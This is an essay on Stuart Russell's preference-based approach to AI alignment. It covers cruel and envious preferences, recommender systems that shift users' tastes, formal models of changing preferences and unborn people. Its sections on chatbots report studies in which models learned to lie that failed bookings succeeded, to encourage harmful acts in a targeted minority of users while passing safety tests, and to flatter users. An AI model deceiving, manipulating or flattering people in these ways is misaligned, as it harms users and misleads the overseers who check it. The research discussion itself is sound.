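The gains of a big enough crowd will outweigh any finite loss to the victim, however large. On Russell's scale, where immediate death is 0 and a maximally happy life is 1, the victim loses at most 1, so each of the 50,000 spectators has to gain only a fifty-thousandth of a maximally happy life. If that life lasts eighty years and every hour counts the same, this is about 14 hours per spectator, or about 50 seconds per viewer for a broadcast to 50 million people.

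### Copying a wish and serving it

Many people's first worry about the third principle is that a machine will copy the bad behaviour it observes. In the forum post *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a retired man who writes science fiction about robots says he can't see why a machine that learns from people wouldn't learn to lie, steal and cheat.

Russell replies in the book that criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. He imagines an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. A machine that watches him will learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, rather than learning to take bribes itself. It will look for ways to help him that don't make anyone else worse off.

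This answers the worry about copying for machines that only predict what people want, but not for systems that learn by imitating people, which is one reason Russell objects to the way companies now train them. Even a machine that would never copy the spectators might still serve them. The official can do without the bribe because it is only a means to something harmless. Likewise, the machine can offer the spectators a chariot race if they want excitement. But it has no harmless substitute if they want a Christian to die, because a convincing fake would please them without fulfilling their preference for a real death.

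Russell sees this problem too. He describes a sadistic Harriet whose loyal robot would look for ways to hurt people, legally or undetectably, and would have to report back so that she could enjoy the harm. He says machines "may need to treat differently those who actively prefer the suffering of others". The writer of the forum post reached much the same view after reading the replies. He accepted that learning about a behaviour differs from adopting it, but still thought preferences alone don't deal with evil.

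### Harsanyi's exclusion

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up people's utilities, wanted to keep cruelty out of the total. In an essay published in 1977, he corrects people's preferences in two steps. He first replaces the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" preferences, which are what they would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. This would remove a Roman's wish to have the Christians killed if he held it only because he wrongly believed they caused the last bad harvest, but it might not remove the same wish in a well-informed Roman who likes watching people die.

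Harsanyi accepts that a cruel preference can be a true one, so he adds a second step, which excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argues that our moral duties to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person, however strong, can't oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't, and its preferences have no right to be counted. In the arena example, this removes the spectators' 1,500,000 units and leaves only the victim's loss.

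The argument is convincing when someone would get hurt, but less so when nobody would. Harsanyi notes that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view. Smart imagined a universe with a single inhabitant, who mistakenly believes that other people exist and delights in their torments. Smart preferred this universe to one in which the same man grieves over the imagined torments, since the man is happy and can't harm anyone. Goodwill seems compatible with this view. So Harsanyi's reason supports a narrower rule, under which a robot could fetch its sadistic owner a violent novel but could never count pleasure in someone's suffering as a reason to cause it or let it happen.

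Harsanyi also does not define an antisocial preference, so a developer who wanted to follow him would have only his four examples and the word "clearly" as guidance. He mentions that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, but complains that Nelson gave no clear criterion, and he leaves the problem for another occasion.

### Envy and pride

Russell thinks it reasonable for designers to put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" against such preferences. One reason for caution is that ill will is much more common than sadism. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. When Sachs said how sad he must be, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his damned neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

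To show how envy and pride work, Russell adds them to the caring factor that gave selfish Ann nine cakes and kind Ben four. Let w stand for a person's own well-being, C for how much Ann cares about Ben, E for her envy and P for her pride. Her envy makes her mind Ben's lead over her, and her pride makes her enjoy her lead over him:

U(Ann) = w(Ann) + C × w(Ben) − E × [w(Ben) − w(Ann)] + P × [w(Ann) − w(Ben)]

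Collecting the terms gives:

U(Ann) = (1 + E + P) × w(Ann) + (C − E − P) × w(Ben)

The net weight that Ann gives to Ben's well-being is therefore C − E − P. If C is 0.3, and E and P are both 0.2, the net weight is −0.1. If Ann's well-being is 10 and Ben's is 12, her utility is 14 − 1.2 = 12.8. If Ben's well-being falls to 7 and hers stays the same, her utility rises to 13.3. Ann is not a sadist, and she cares about Ben, but ordinary envy and pride make her better off when he is worse off, just as mild sadism would.

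Russell warns that the formula is somewhat oversimplified, and in this example the simplification changes the result. The formula applies envy and pride together, whoever is ahead. Ann would more naturally feel envy only when Ben is ahead and pride only when she is. Her net weight on Ben's well-being would then be 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 in both cases, so she would always wish him well. She would want him to fall only if her envy were stronger than her caring, and even then she might be kind to him once he had fallen behind. Russell's general point still holds, but his formula exaggerates how often ordinary envy turns into ill will.

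These motives are also hard to separate by watching people. Suppose Ann has C = 0.8 and E = P = 0.1. Russell's formula then gives her own well-being a weight of 1.2 and Ben's a weight of 0.6. If she instead had C = 0.5 and no envy or pride, the weights would be 1 and 0.5. In both cases she cares exactly twice as much about herself as about Ben, so she makes the same choices. A robot ordered to ignore envy and pride couldn't determine from her choices how much to ignore.

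Even if the robot knew all three numbers, its designers would have to decide what ignoring them means. In the earlier case where Ann's net weight is −0.1, suppose Ben has no feelings about her either way. The robot divides cakes between them as before, and each person's well-being equals the square root of their number of cakes.

| What the robot counts | Weight on Ann's well-being | Weight on Ben's well-being | Ann's share of the cakes |
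|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in both utilities | 1.4 | 0.9 | 71% |
| Everything, but with Ann's negative weight on Ben set to zero | 1.4 | 1.0 | 66% |
| Ann's caring, but not her envy or pride | 1.0 | 1.3 | 37% |
| Only each person's own well-being | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

With no filter, Ann's envy and pride give her most of the cakes. Removing her negative weight on Ben barely helps him, because envy and pride also raise the weight she gives herself from 1 to 1.4. The third row follows Harsanyi in excluding envy and pride as motives, but Ann then gets less than Ben because the robot counts her kindness and Ben has none. The last row looks fairest, but it ignores Ann's kindness as well as her envy.

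### What a filter does to status

Much of what people want is relative to what others have, including the positional goods that Russell discusses, such as an Olympic medal or the biggest house in the street. A robot that gave no weight to being ahead would value the house only for its extra rooms and the medal only for its material.

Filtering out preferences about status might spare people wasteful competition over houses. Suppose Ann and Ben can each build an extension that costs 5 and adds 2 in comfort. If only one of them builds, that person gains 6 in status and the other loses 6. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up 3 worse off than if neither had. A robot that served them jointly would advise against building even without a filter, because Ann's gains in status cancel Ben's losses when the robot adds them up.

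A filter matters more when the gains and losses don't cancel. In a race, the winner may gain far more than the losers lose, and most of the losers are glad they ran. A filter that excluded every wish to outdo others could lead a robot to treat races as worthless, which would be a pity. Designers could instead exclude only the wish that others have worse lives, and allow the wish to finish ahead of them. Russell notes that pride and envy usually concern visible things like possessions, and a runner can want to beat a rival without wanting him to be unhappy.

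Resentment is harder to dismiss, although it is on Harsanyi's list. Suppose Ann resents Ben because their employer pays him more for the same work. A robot that deleted her resentment would also delete her complaint about unfair pay, unless it found the unfairness in some other way. *The Value of Envy* mentions researchers who find envy behind sabotage, assassination and the Nazi persecution of the Jews, but argues that people who conclude we could do without envy don't fully understand it. Russell worries that pride and envy, at least in positive forms such as self-respect and admiration for others, may be essential to self-esteem.

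He is more willing to give up revenge. He says the wish to see wrongdoers suffer helps keep people in line, but a policy of deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. Such a policy would weigh the harm of a punishment against its benefits to society. He may be right about the effects on crime, but a victim who thinks the offender deserves to suffer would probably not accept such a policy as a substitute.

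### Who decides what doesn't count

Even if the robot knew precisely how strong Ann's caring, envy and pride are, that knowledge wouldn't give it a reason to count the first and ignore the others. All three are preferences in Russell's sense. Somebody has to add the moral judgement that wishing people well deserves weight and wishing them ill doesn't. The machine's only objective is then to realize the preferences its designers approve of, rather than human preferences in general.

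Russell writes that AI researchers should "definitely not be in the business of deciding what human preferences should be", but nine pages later he lets designers favor some preferences over others. Those designers are still deciding which wishes the machine may act on, though a defender could rightly say that this differs from deciding what people should want, since the spectators remain free to want whatever they like. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* includes antisocial preferences among the problems it describes as unsolvable while people treat preferences as the basis of all value.

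In a related objection, Heath (1988) argues in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* that Harsanyi's first step, which sets aside choices people make rashly or in strong excitement, leaves the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual liberty. The liberty objection has little force against excluding cruel preferences, because excluding them protects the victim's liberty. The consistency objection does apply, because a theory that starts from what people want and then discards some of it needs a standard from somewhere else.

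Perhaps the standard could come from people's preferences too. One reply in *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil* points out that we have preferences about our preferences. Most people today would presumably say that a robot shouldn't help a sadist, and a machine could learn this from them as it learns their other preferences. This is Russell's best reply, because it doesn't depend on the developers' opinions. It would probably settle most cases in a society whose members broadly oppose cruelty.

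Asking everyone in the arena whether bloodlust should count wouldn't have helped. Each spectator would lose 30 units if it didn't, so the robot would get the same totals as before, 1,500,000 units for counting it and 1,000,000 against. The robot could ignore the spectators' answers because they come from bloodlust, but that would assume bloodlust shouldn't count, which is what it was asking. Asking people who didn't know whether they would be a spectator or the victim wouldn't help either. Each would face a 1 in 50,001 chance of the lions and would otherwise enjoy the show, for an expected gain of about 10 units. Their dread of the lions wouldn't change this result, because Harsanyi measures utility by the risks people are willing to take, so the victim's loss of 1,000,000 already includes that dread.

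Some people also approve of their own worst preferences. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus warns that solving the alignment problem won't necessarily lead to a good future, and he worries most about malevolent personality traits and fanatical ideologies. A sadist might be ashamed of his urges and want a robot to ignore them, but a fanatic endorses his preferences on principle, so asking him what he thinks of them only confirms them.

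Russell told Gardels that a right to life trumps a religious belief every time, which suggests a different solution. He concluded from this that there is an upper bound on how much weight a religious belief can have. But a right that trumps preferences every time has to hold against a crowd of any size, and an upper bound doesn't guarantee that. If we limit each spectator to 10 units, the victim outweighs a crowd of 50,000 but loses to one of 100,001.

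Russell doesn't go that far in *Human Compatible*, where he says a machine should give some weight, but not infinite weight, to the unhappiness people feel when somebody breaks a moral rule they believe in. His remark to Gardels is the better guide to the arena case. The right would need careful wording, because a robot that drives across town for a pizza exposes pedestrians to a tiny risk of death, and hardly anyone thinks this violates their right to life. But however Russell words it, the right limits what a machine may do to satisfy preferences, and the first principle contains no such limit.

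### Harm without ill will

Excluding malice wouldn't protect everyone, because people can gain from somebody's suffering without wanting it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped under equipment in a television station during a World Cup match. He is getting painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. If those minutes are worth a tenth of a unit of utility to each of 50 million viewers, the interruption would lose them 5 million units in total. The robot should then leave him there until the match ends, unless his pain outweighs that loss. Excluding malice wouldn't change this result, because none of the viewers wishes him any harm.

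Russell discusses the more familiar case of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one person and taking their organs. He answers that no utilitarian would consider this, because such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone. Harsanyi develops this kind of argument in more detail. He thinks we should ask which rule would have the best results if everybody knew about it, instead of judging each act separately. If people could break a promise whenever this did slightly more good than keeping it, nobody could rely on promises. For similar reasons, he thinks society should protect rights even when violating one would do some immediate good, except perhaps in very rare and special cases.

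This argument works well for organs, since anyone could be the next donor, but less well when the victims all come from a group that most people don't belong to. Suppose the spectators come for the lions and bear the Christians no grudge, so Harsanyi can't exclude their pleasure as malicious. Each Christian in the city loses 100 units from the fear of being next. If there are 6,000 Christians, they lose 600,000 units in total, which is more than the show's surplus of 500,000, so the rule against killing them has better results. If there are 2,000, they lose only 200,000 and the show goes ahead. The argument therefore gives the least protection to the smallest minorities, who probably need it most.

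### Preferences about how other people live

Tasioulas also objects that racism, sexism and other prejudices influence many preferences, and that other preferences are adaptations to oppression. Prejudice doesn't always involve a wish that anyone be worse off. Suppose thirty people in a street don't want a family of another religion to move in, but would be happy for the family to prosper elsewhere. In Russell's formula, the neighbours could have a positive caring factor and no envy or pride. If the house is worth 100 units to the family and the neighbours would each lose 5, the total is 100 − 150 = −50, and a robot that added up their preferences would keep the family out.

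Harsanyi's first step deals with part of this problem. If the neighbours falsely expect the newcomers to bring crime, their true preferences might not include keeping them out. But some may know the facts and still want neighbours who worship as they do.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a more general remedy in the 1970s. He distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets for themselves, from external preferences, about what other people should get. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty people want to swim and fifty want to see plays. Another twenty would use neither, but they admire athletes and vote for the pool, which wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from both their own preferences and those of people who approve of them. He thought that counting external preferences this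 way fails to treat people as equals, and that one purpose of rights is to prevent this.

His distinction would suit a machine in one respect, because a robot could apply it by identifying what a preference is about, without judging whether the preference is decent. In the street example, the robot would ignore the neighbours' 150 units and let the family move in. But it would also have to ignore kind preferences, such as a mother's wish that her daughter do well at school or Ben's concern for Ann. If the designers kept the kind preferences and excluded only the hostile or prejudiced ones, they would again be judging which preferences are good.

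Personal and external preferences are also hard to separate. Dworkin described a white law student who wants white classmates. This is a preference about the student's own life, but it depends on a prejudice about other people. Suppose one of the neighbours moves away soon after the family arrives. She may have wanted to live closer to her sister, or disliked the noise or the family's religion. A robot couldn't learn which it was by watching her pack. It could ask her, but if she knows that it ignores external preferences, she has a good reason to say it was the noise.

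## A recommendation system that changes what its users want

In the earlier cases, people's preferences existed before the machine started observing them, but a machine can also change what people want. Russell's main example in *Human Compatible* is the software that decides what people see on social media. Companies typically build it to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. The system could do this by showing users things they already like, but Russell thinks it will find a better way, which is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the results. He is more careful in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he says only that the effect may be contributing to polarization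 and extremism.

### How clicks could reward changing a reader

Suppose a system shows Harriet ten articles a day. Her interests are mixed, so she clicks on about three. If the system showed her angry political articles for ten days, she would click on only one a day during that time, but would then be a partisan who clicks on six. Over thirty days, leaving her interests alone yields 90 clicks, while changing them yields 10 × 1 + 20 × 6 = 130. Over two weeks, changing them yields 34 clicks, compared with 42. A system that maximizes clicks therefore has an incentive to change her if it plans a month ahead, but not if it plans two weeks ahead.

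No programmer has to intend this. A reinforcement learning system repeats whatever earns reward, and Harriet's tastes are part of the environment it learns about.

A system that maximizes only the next click would never deliberately change a user's tastes to get more clicks later, but it could still change them by accident. If angry articles happen to attract her today, it will show her more of them, and her tastes may drift. To her, this feed might look much the same as one from a system that changes her tastes deliberately, but making a system plan less far ahead would prevent only the deliberate change.

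Russell later studied the problem with colleagues at Berkeley in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024). They consider simple cases in which a machine can permanently change a person's preferences. They prove that if the changed preferences allow a higher average reward than the machine could earn otherwise, a machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Short-sighted machines aren't safe either, because they have no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets a click today but leaves readers disillusioned. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding this effect was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning.

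### What happens on real feeds

Simulations confirm that the incentive exists. In earlier work that Carroll and colleagues build on, recommenders trained to maximize engagement learned to shift the tastes of simulated users. When recommenders stayed within a range of influence that their designers considered safe, they avoided such shifts and still kept users engaged. But simulated users change only in the ways their programmers allow, so these results can't show how easily real people change.

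Evidence from real platforms is less alarming than Russell's account. Reason, a libertarian magazine that has defended recommendation algorithms, cites a 2021 study that found little evidence that YouTube's recommendations were driving attention to content the researchers classed as far-right or "anti-woke". Anti-woke content was growing in popularity, but the researchers thought this could be explained by preferences that viewers already had and showed across the web as a whole.

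Field experiments offer a better test because they assign feeds at random. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual algorithmic one. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and level of polarization did not measurably change. However, in a ten-day experiment on X, published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reranked the feeds of about 1,250 users to show more or less partisan hostility, and this changed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

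The X experiment shows that a feed can change how people feel, but the researchers chose the ranking themselves, so it doesn't show that a system would learn to do this to get clicks. The Facebook experiment counts against large, quick effects on the average user. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure, because its participants had already used the algorithm for years, and about effects on a small group of unusually susceptible people. If 2 percent of users moved by 20 points and the rest didn't move, the average would move by only 0.4 points.

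### Chatbots that learn from approval

In one experiment, a language model learned to find a small group of susceptible users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small chatbot that Meta had developed and trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. Some users wanted to book a trip but couldn't see whether the booking tool had worked. Others confided that they wanted to steal or take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up for encouragement. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was telling some users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging others to give in to temptation.

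The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from hints of traits such as gullibility, and gave everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no worse than before.

Mixing in ordinary safety training did little good, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about success and began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

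The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the weaknesses into them. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, so the chatbot mostly exploited wishes that users already had. In one setting, which came closer to Russell's claim, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, but they suspect that a chatbot could learn to pick out the few people who do behave this way.

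Companies' ordinary training can produce a milder fault called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens when a company trains a chatbot on people's ratings. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot agrees 30 percent of the time before training. Raters tend to prefer agreement, so the reward based on their ratings is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Agreement rises from 30 to 54 percent if β is 1, and to 76 percent if β is 2.

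If the chatbot had initially agreed only 1 percent of the time, a β of 1 would have raised this to less than 3 percent. So biased ratings do the most damage where the chatbot was about equally likely to agree or disagree. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to keep it from rising, which in this example takes a penalty of 1. Designers can call agreement a fault when the user's belief is false, but they have no comparable test for whether someone has come to want the wrong thing.

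Sycophancy can also change what people want to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the chatbots took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

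This study is better evidence than the simulations because the people and their quarrels were real. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single conversation, so we don't know whether anyone failed to apologize as a result. But the study shows that a machine can make people less willing to mend a relationship and get better ratings for doing so.

### Which Harriet counts

The first principle doesn't forbid any of this. Suppose that Harriet, left alone, will have a future that she scores at 6 out of 10. If the machine influences her, her later self will score her future at 9, but her original self would score it at 2. Under the principle, the machine should maximize the realization of human preferences, and both selves have human preferences. The machine should therefore influence her if the later self's preferences count, but leave her alone if the original self's do.

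Preferences, in Russell's sense, rank whole futures, so a defender could argue that Harriet's current preferences already cover what she might become and count against it. This is a natural reading of the principle, but it treats whatever she happens to want on the day the machine arrives as final. The machine would have to stop her from changing her mind in ways she would later be glad of.

The machine could instead update its estimate of Harriet's preferences as she changes, but once influenced, she will click on the articles, praise the feed and say she has never been happier. Under the third principle, all of that is evidence that the machine is serving her well. Making the machine uncertain about her preferences doesn't solve this, because even exact knowledge of all three scores wouldn't determine which self it should serve.

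### The dynamic-reward model

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem. A Markov decision process, the usual description of a task in reinforcement learning, has a single reward function that scores every step. They replace it with a dynamic-reward version:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the machine can take. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" a person can be in, which include preferences, beliefs and moods. T gives the probability that an action will lead to a particular new state of the world and of the person. R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ, so the same step can be scored differently in different cognitive states. If no single plan is best according to the reward functions of all the cognitive states a person could come to be in, the case is called "normatively ambiguous".

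In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. If it stops showing them, he goes back to his old self. His two possible selves score each step as follows.

| What the system does | Bob as he is now | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

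Suppose there are three steps. Bob as he is now scores doing nothing at every step at 30, and being shown conspiracy theories at every step at −300. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would score doing nothing at −300 and the conspiracy theories at +300. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at the time, the first conspiracy theory scores −100, because he is still his old self, but the next two score +100 each. The total is 100, which is more than the 30 for doing nothing, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

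Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it means for a machine to be aligned with someone like Bob. The last column gives the result for these three steps.

| Notion | How the machine judges a plan | Main weakness | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the self at that time | Change pays if the new self is easier to please | Influenced |
| Final reward | Every step by the last self | Any change is fine if the person ends up approving | Influenced |
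| Initial reward | Every step by the first self | Locks in whatever the person wanted at the start | Left alone |
| Natural shifts | Each step by the self the person would have had without the machine | Can't help people improve on what they would have become anyway | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the person must change exactly as they would have without the machine | Often allows nothing except inaction | Left alone |
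| Myopic | Only the next step, by the current self | Falls for clickbait and plans poorly | Left alone |
| Privileged | Every step by one self that the designers choose | Somebody has to choose it | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every possible self must score the plan at least as high as inaction | A single self can veto anything | Left alone |

The notions that leave Bob alone can do harm in other cases. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrived, optimizing for initial reward would keep him one, even if he began to recover. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable. The natural-shifts and myopic notions lead to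 the same result, because he would have kept his ambition without the machine.

Unambiguous improvement avoids both mistakes, but it would also stop the machine from helping Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has some energy she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she's tired. The scores are the same as Bob's: 10 and −100 for tired Diana, −100 and 100 for energetic Diana. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. Since the scores are identical, no formula that uses only these numbers can produce both results.

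Bob's two selves can exaggerate their scores, just as Ann and Ben could. Carroll and colleagues argue that if Bob scored becoming a conspiracy theorist far below −100 to show how much he dreaded it, the conspiracy theorist could raise his own score in response, and so on without end. Comparing the two selves' scores also requires a common scale, as it did for Ann and Ben.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, but they remain cautiously optimistic. People often help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it, and machines might learn to do it about as well. This is reasonable for a friend who knows both Bob and Diana, but less reassuring for a company that must choose one objective for all its users and earns more when they stay longer.

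### Preferences that hardship has shaped

Five of the eight notions are meant to protect people by measuring the machine's influence against what they want now or would have come to want without the machine. This works badly if people already want too little because of their circumstances. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what they can get. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of justice if their lack of options has shaped those wants.

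Amartya Sen cited a health survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after the great famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although there was no reason to think the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met women in southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation.

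A robot that followed the third principle would have noticed that these women rarely complained and might have concluded that clean water mattered little to them. It could correct for this only if its theory of human error included a reason to treat their resignation as a mistake. A strict rule against influencing anyone would also have ruled out the government programme, because the programme changed what the women wanted.

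Russell could say that the robot doesn't need to change the women's minds first. He reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that even a robot that knows nothing about people's preferences will tend to take actions that increase their options. Such a robot might help provide clean water, and the women could then decide whether to use it. This answer works well for water, which people will drink once they have it. It works less well for a mother who has learned to think that school is wasted on girls, because a new school won't help her daughter if she doesn't send her there.

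But designers can't discount every preference formed under constraint. A climber who loses the use of her legs may come to love chess, and a robot would insult her by treating that love as damage and steering her back to the mountains. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences on similar grounds. The climber and the mother both adjusted to what was possible, so the robot can't distinguish their cases by how their preferences arose and needs a view about what girls are entitled to.

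### Giving weight to past and future selves

Russell cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* on the philosophical problem of how to decide when a person's selves disagree. Pettigrew proposes that someone facing a choice should take a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value each outcome, counting the selves she would have if that outcome came about. A future self might get more weight the more it has in common with the present one, and a past self might get some for sacrifices it made for the person's benefit.

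In Harriet's case, let w be the weight on her later self and 1 − w the weight on her original self. If the machine leaves her alone, her preferences stay the same and the outcome is worth 6. If it influences her, the outcome is worth 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w. This is more than 6 if w is above 4/7 (about 57 percent). With equal weights, the influenced outcome is worth 5.5, so the machine leaves her alone.

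If each self is weighted by how long it lasts, which might seem fair, the machine should influence Harriet as early as possible. If the influence takes a month and she lives for another forty years, her later self gets nearly all the weight. Weighting selves by how much they have in common with her present self protects her better, because a machine that turned her into a very different person would reduce the weight of that person's approval. But this weighting would also count against conversions and educations that people are grateful for all their lives.

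Pettigrew's proposal suits a person deciding about her own life, since she can choose the weights herself and accept the consequences. If a machine chooses for her, either its designers set the weights or it has to learn them from her. The original Harriet and the influenced one might give different answers, and averaging their answers requires weights too.

### Preferences about how preferences change

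Russell's response in *Human Compatible* is that designers should not give machines a reason to change people's preferences. He also suggests consulting people's preferences about the processes by which their preferences change. Harriet can have a preference about such a process without knowing what she will want afterwards. She might believe, for example, that people tend to end up with better preferences after they travel, argue with thoughtful friends or spend time alone thinking. This differs from saying she would like to want less cake, in which case she already prefers a future with less cake and just needs help acting on it.

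This response is good because it explains the difference between Bob and Diana. Diana presumably got a personal trainer so that it would push her when she was tired, while Bob never asked anyone to make him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting each self score the change from one self to another. Harriet would probably give a very low score to changing her politics to increase a company's clicks. On Russell's view, that is a reason not to change them, even if she would be delighted with the result.

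His advice not to reward machines for changing people is harder to follow. A designer can leave preference change out of the reward, but the machine may still cause it as a side effect, as Harriet's feed did. To rule out such effects, designers would have to know what Harriet would have wanted without the machine, which is hard to tell when she uses it every day. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* quotes a principle from the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism that people should shape technologies "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans", but a machine teacher would have to shape its students to do its job well.

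Russell told ERR that when children hand their thinking over to a machine, their own abilities decline frighteningly fast, and that a useful machine teacher would motivate them instead of just giving them answers. Motivating a child who wants only the answer means changing what the child wants. An adult who signs up for a course has agreed to the process, even if she can't foresee what she will come to care about. A seven-year-old may have no opinion about how her preferences should develop, or may prefer whichever process takes the least work. Her parents and teachers therefore decide for her, and most people think they should. This is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about what is good for her that may have no basis in her own preferences.

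With persuasion, much depends on how the process is described. Suppose Harriet says she is happy for arguments to change her mind. A chatbot could then give her only true arguments, all on one side, and leave out whatever would make her hesitate. The simulated smokers' chatbot left things out in much the same way. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often than the honest one did. Harriet could reply that she agreed only to fair arguments. The machine would then have to learn what she considers fair. That seems possible, since people readily complain when they discover that something was left out.

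A greater difficulty is that preferences about processes can change too. The people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If asked afterwards, they might well have called this an acceptable way to form an opinion about a quarrel. A system that needs Harriet's permission to influence her therefore has an incentive to first influence what she will permit.

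Designers could prevent this by sticking to what Harriet said at the start, but then she couldn't change her mind for good reasons. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Alice can never correct a mistake if the assistant always obeys her first request, but that request was pointless if it always obeys her latest one. Designers could instead allow each small change that the person approves of at the time. But if Harriet accepts any shift of one point on a 100-point political scale, fifty shifts can take her from the centre to an extreme that she would have rejected at the start.

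Requiring the approval of both the earlier and the later self would stop the worst abuses, but it would also prevent some good changes. A young man from an intolerant family, for example, might be horrified to learn how tolerant university would make him. Designers could instead require that a method still work when the person knows exactly how it works and why the machine is using it. Diana's trainer would pass that test, and so would most good teaching, but secretly steering Harriet towards more predictable clicks probably would not. Most people today would welcome such a rule. But a machine could persuade Harriet to stop caring about the rule, so to protect her, the machine has to follow it even after she stops caring.

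## People not yet born, and animals

A system that changes Harriet's tastes is dealing with a person who already exists. But a machine that planned the world's energy, housing and health care for the next two centuries would affect how many children people have, when and with whom, so it would help determine who is alive in 200 years. The machine could not observe those people's behaviour when making its plan, and many of them would exist only if it chose one plan rather than another.

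Russell writes in *Human Compatible*, soon after stating the first principle, that treating everyone equally needs many qualifications, and that perhaps the most important concerns "the possibly vast number of people not yet born". He expects the question to become practical because people will probably ask AI systems for help with climate change, and some of the solutions may limit or reduce the population. Governments already make such choices, as China did with its one-child policy of 1979.

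### Counting people who don't exist yet

Machines can't observe the behaviour of people not yet born, but this is the smaller problem. People alive in 200 years will almost certainly want clean air, enough to eat and freedom from pain, and a machine can infer this from people alive now. Although it can't infer what they will think of our music or religions, it can avoid destroying things they might value.

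It is harder to say how much their preferences should count. On a narrow reading of the first principle, only living people have preferences for the machine to realize, and later generations matter because we care about them. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley points out that assistance games may already commit us to a similar view, because they pool the preferences of people who exist. He warns that this could lead to what economists call a dictatorship of the present.

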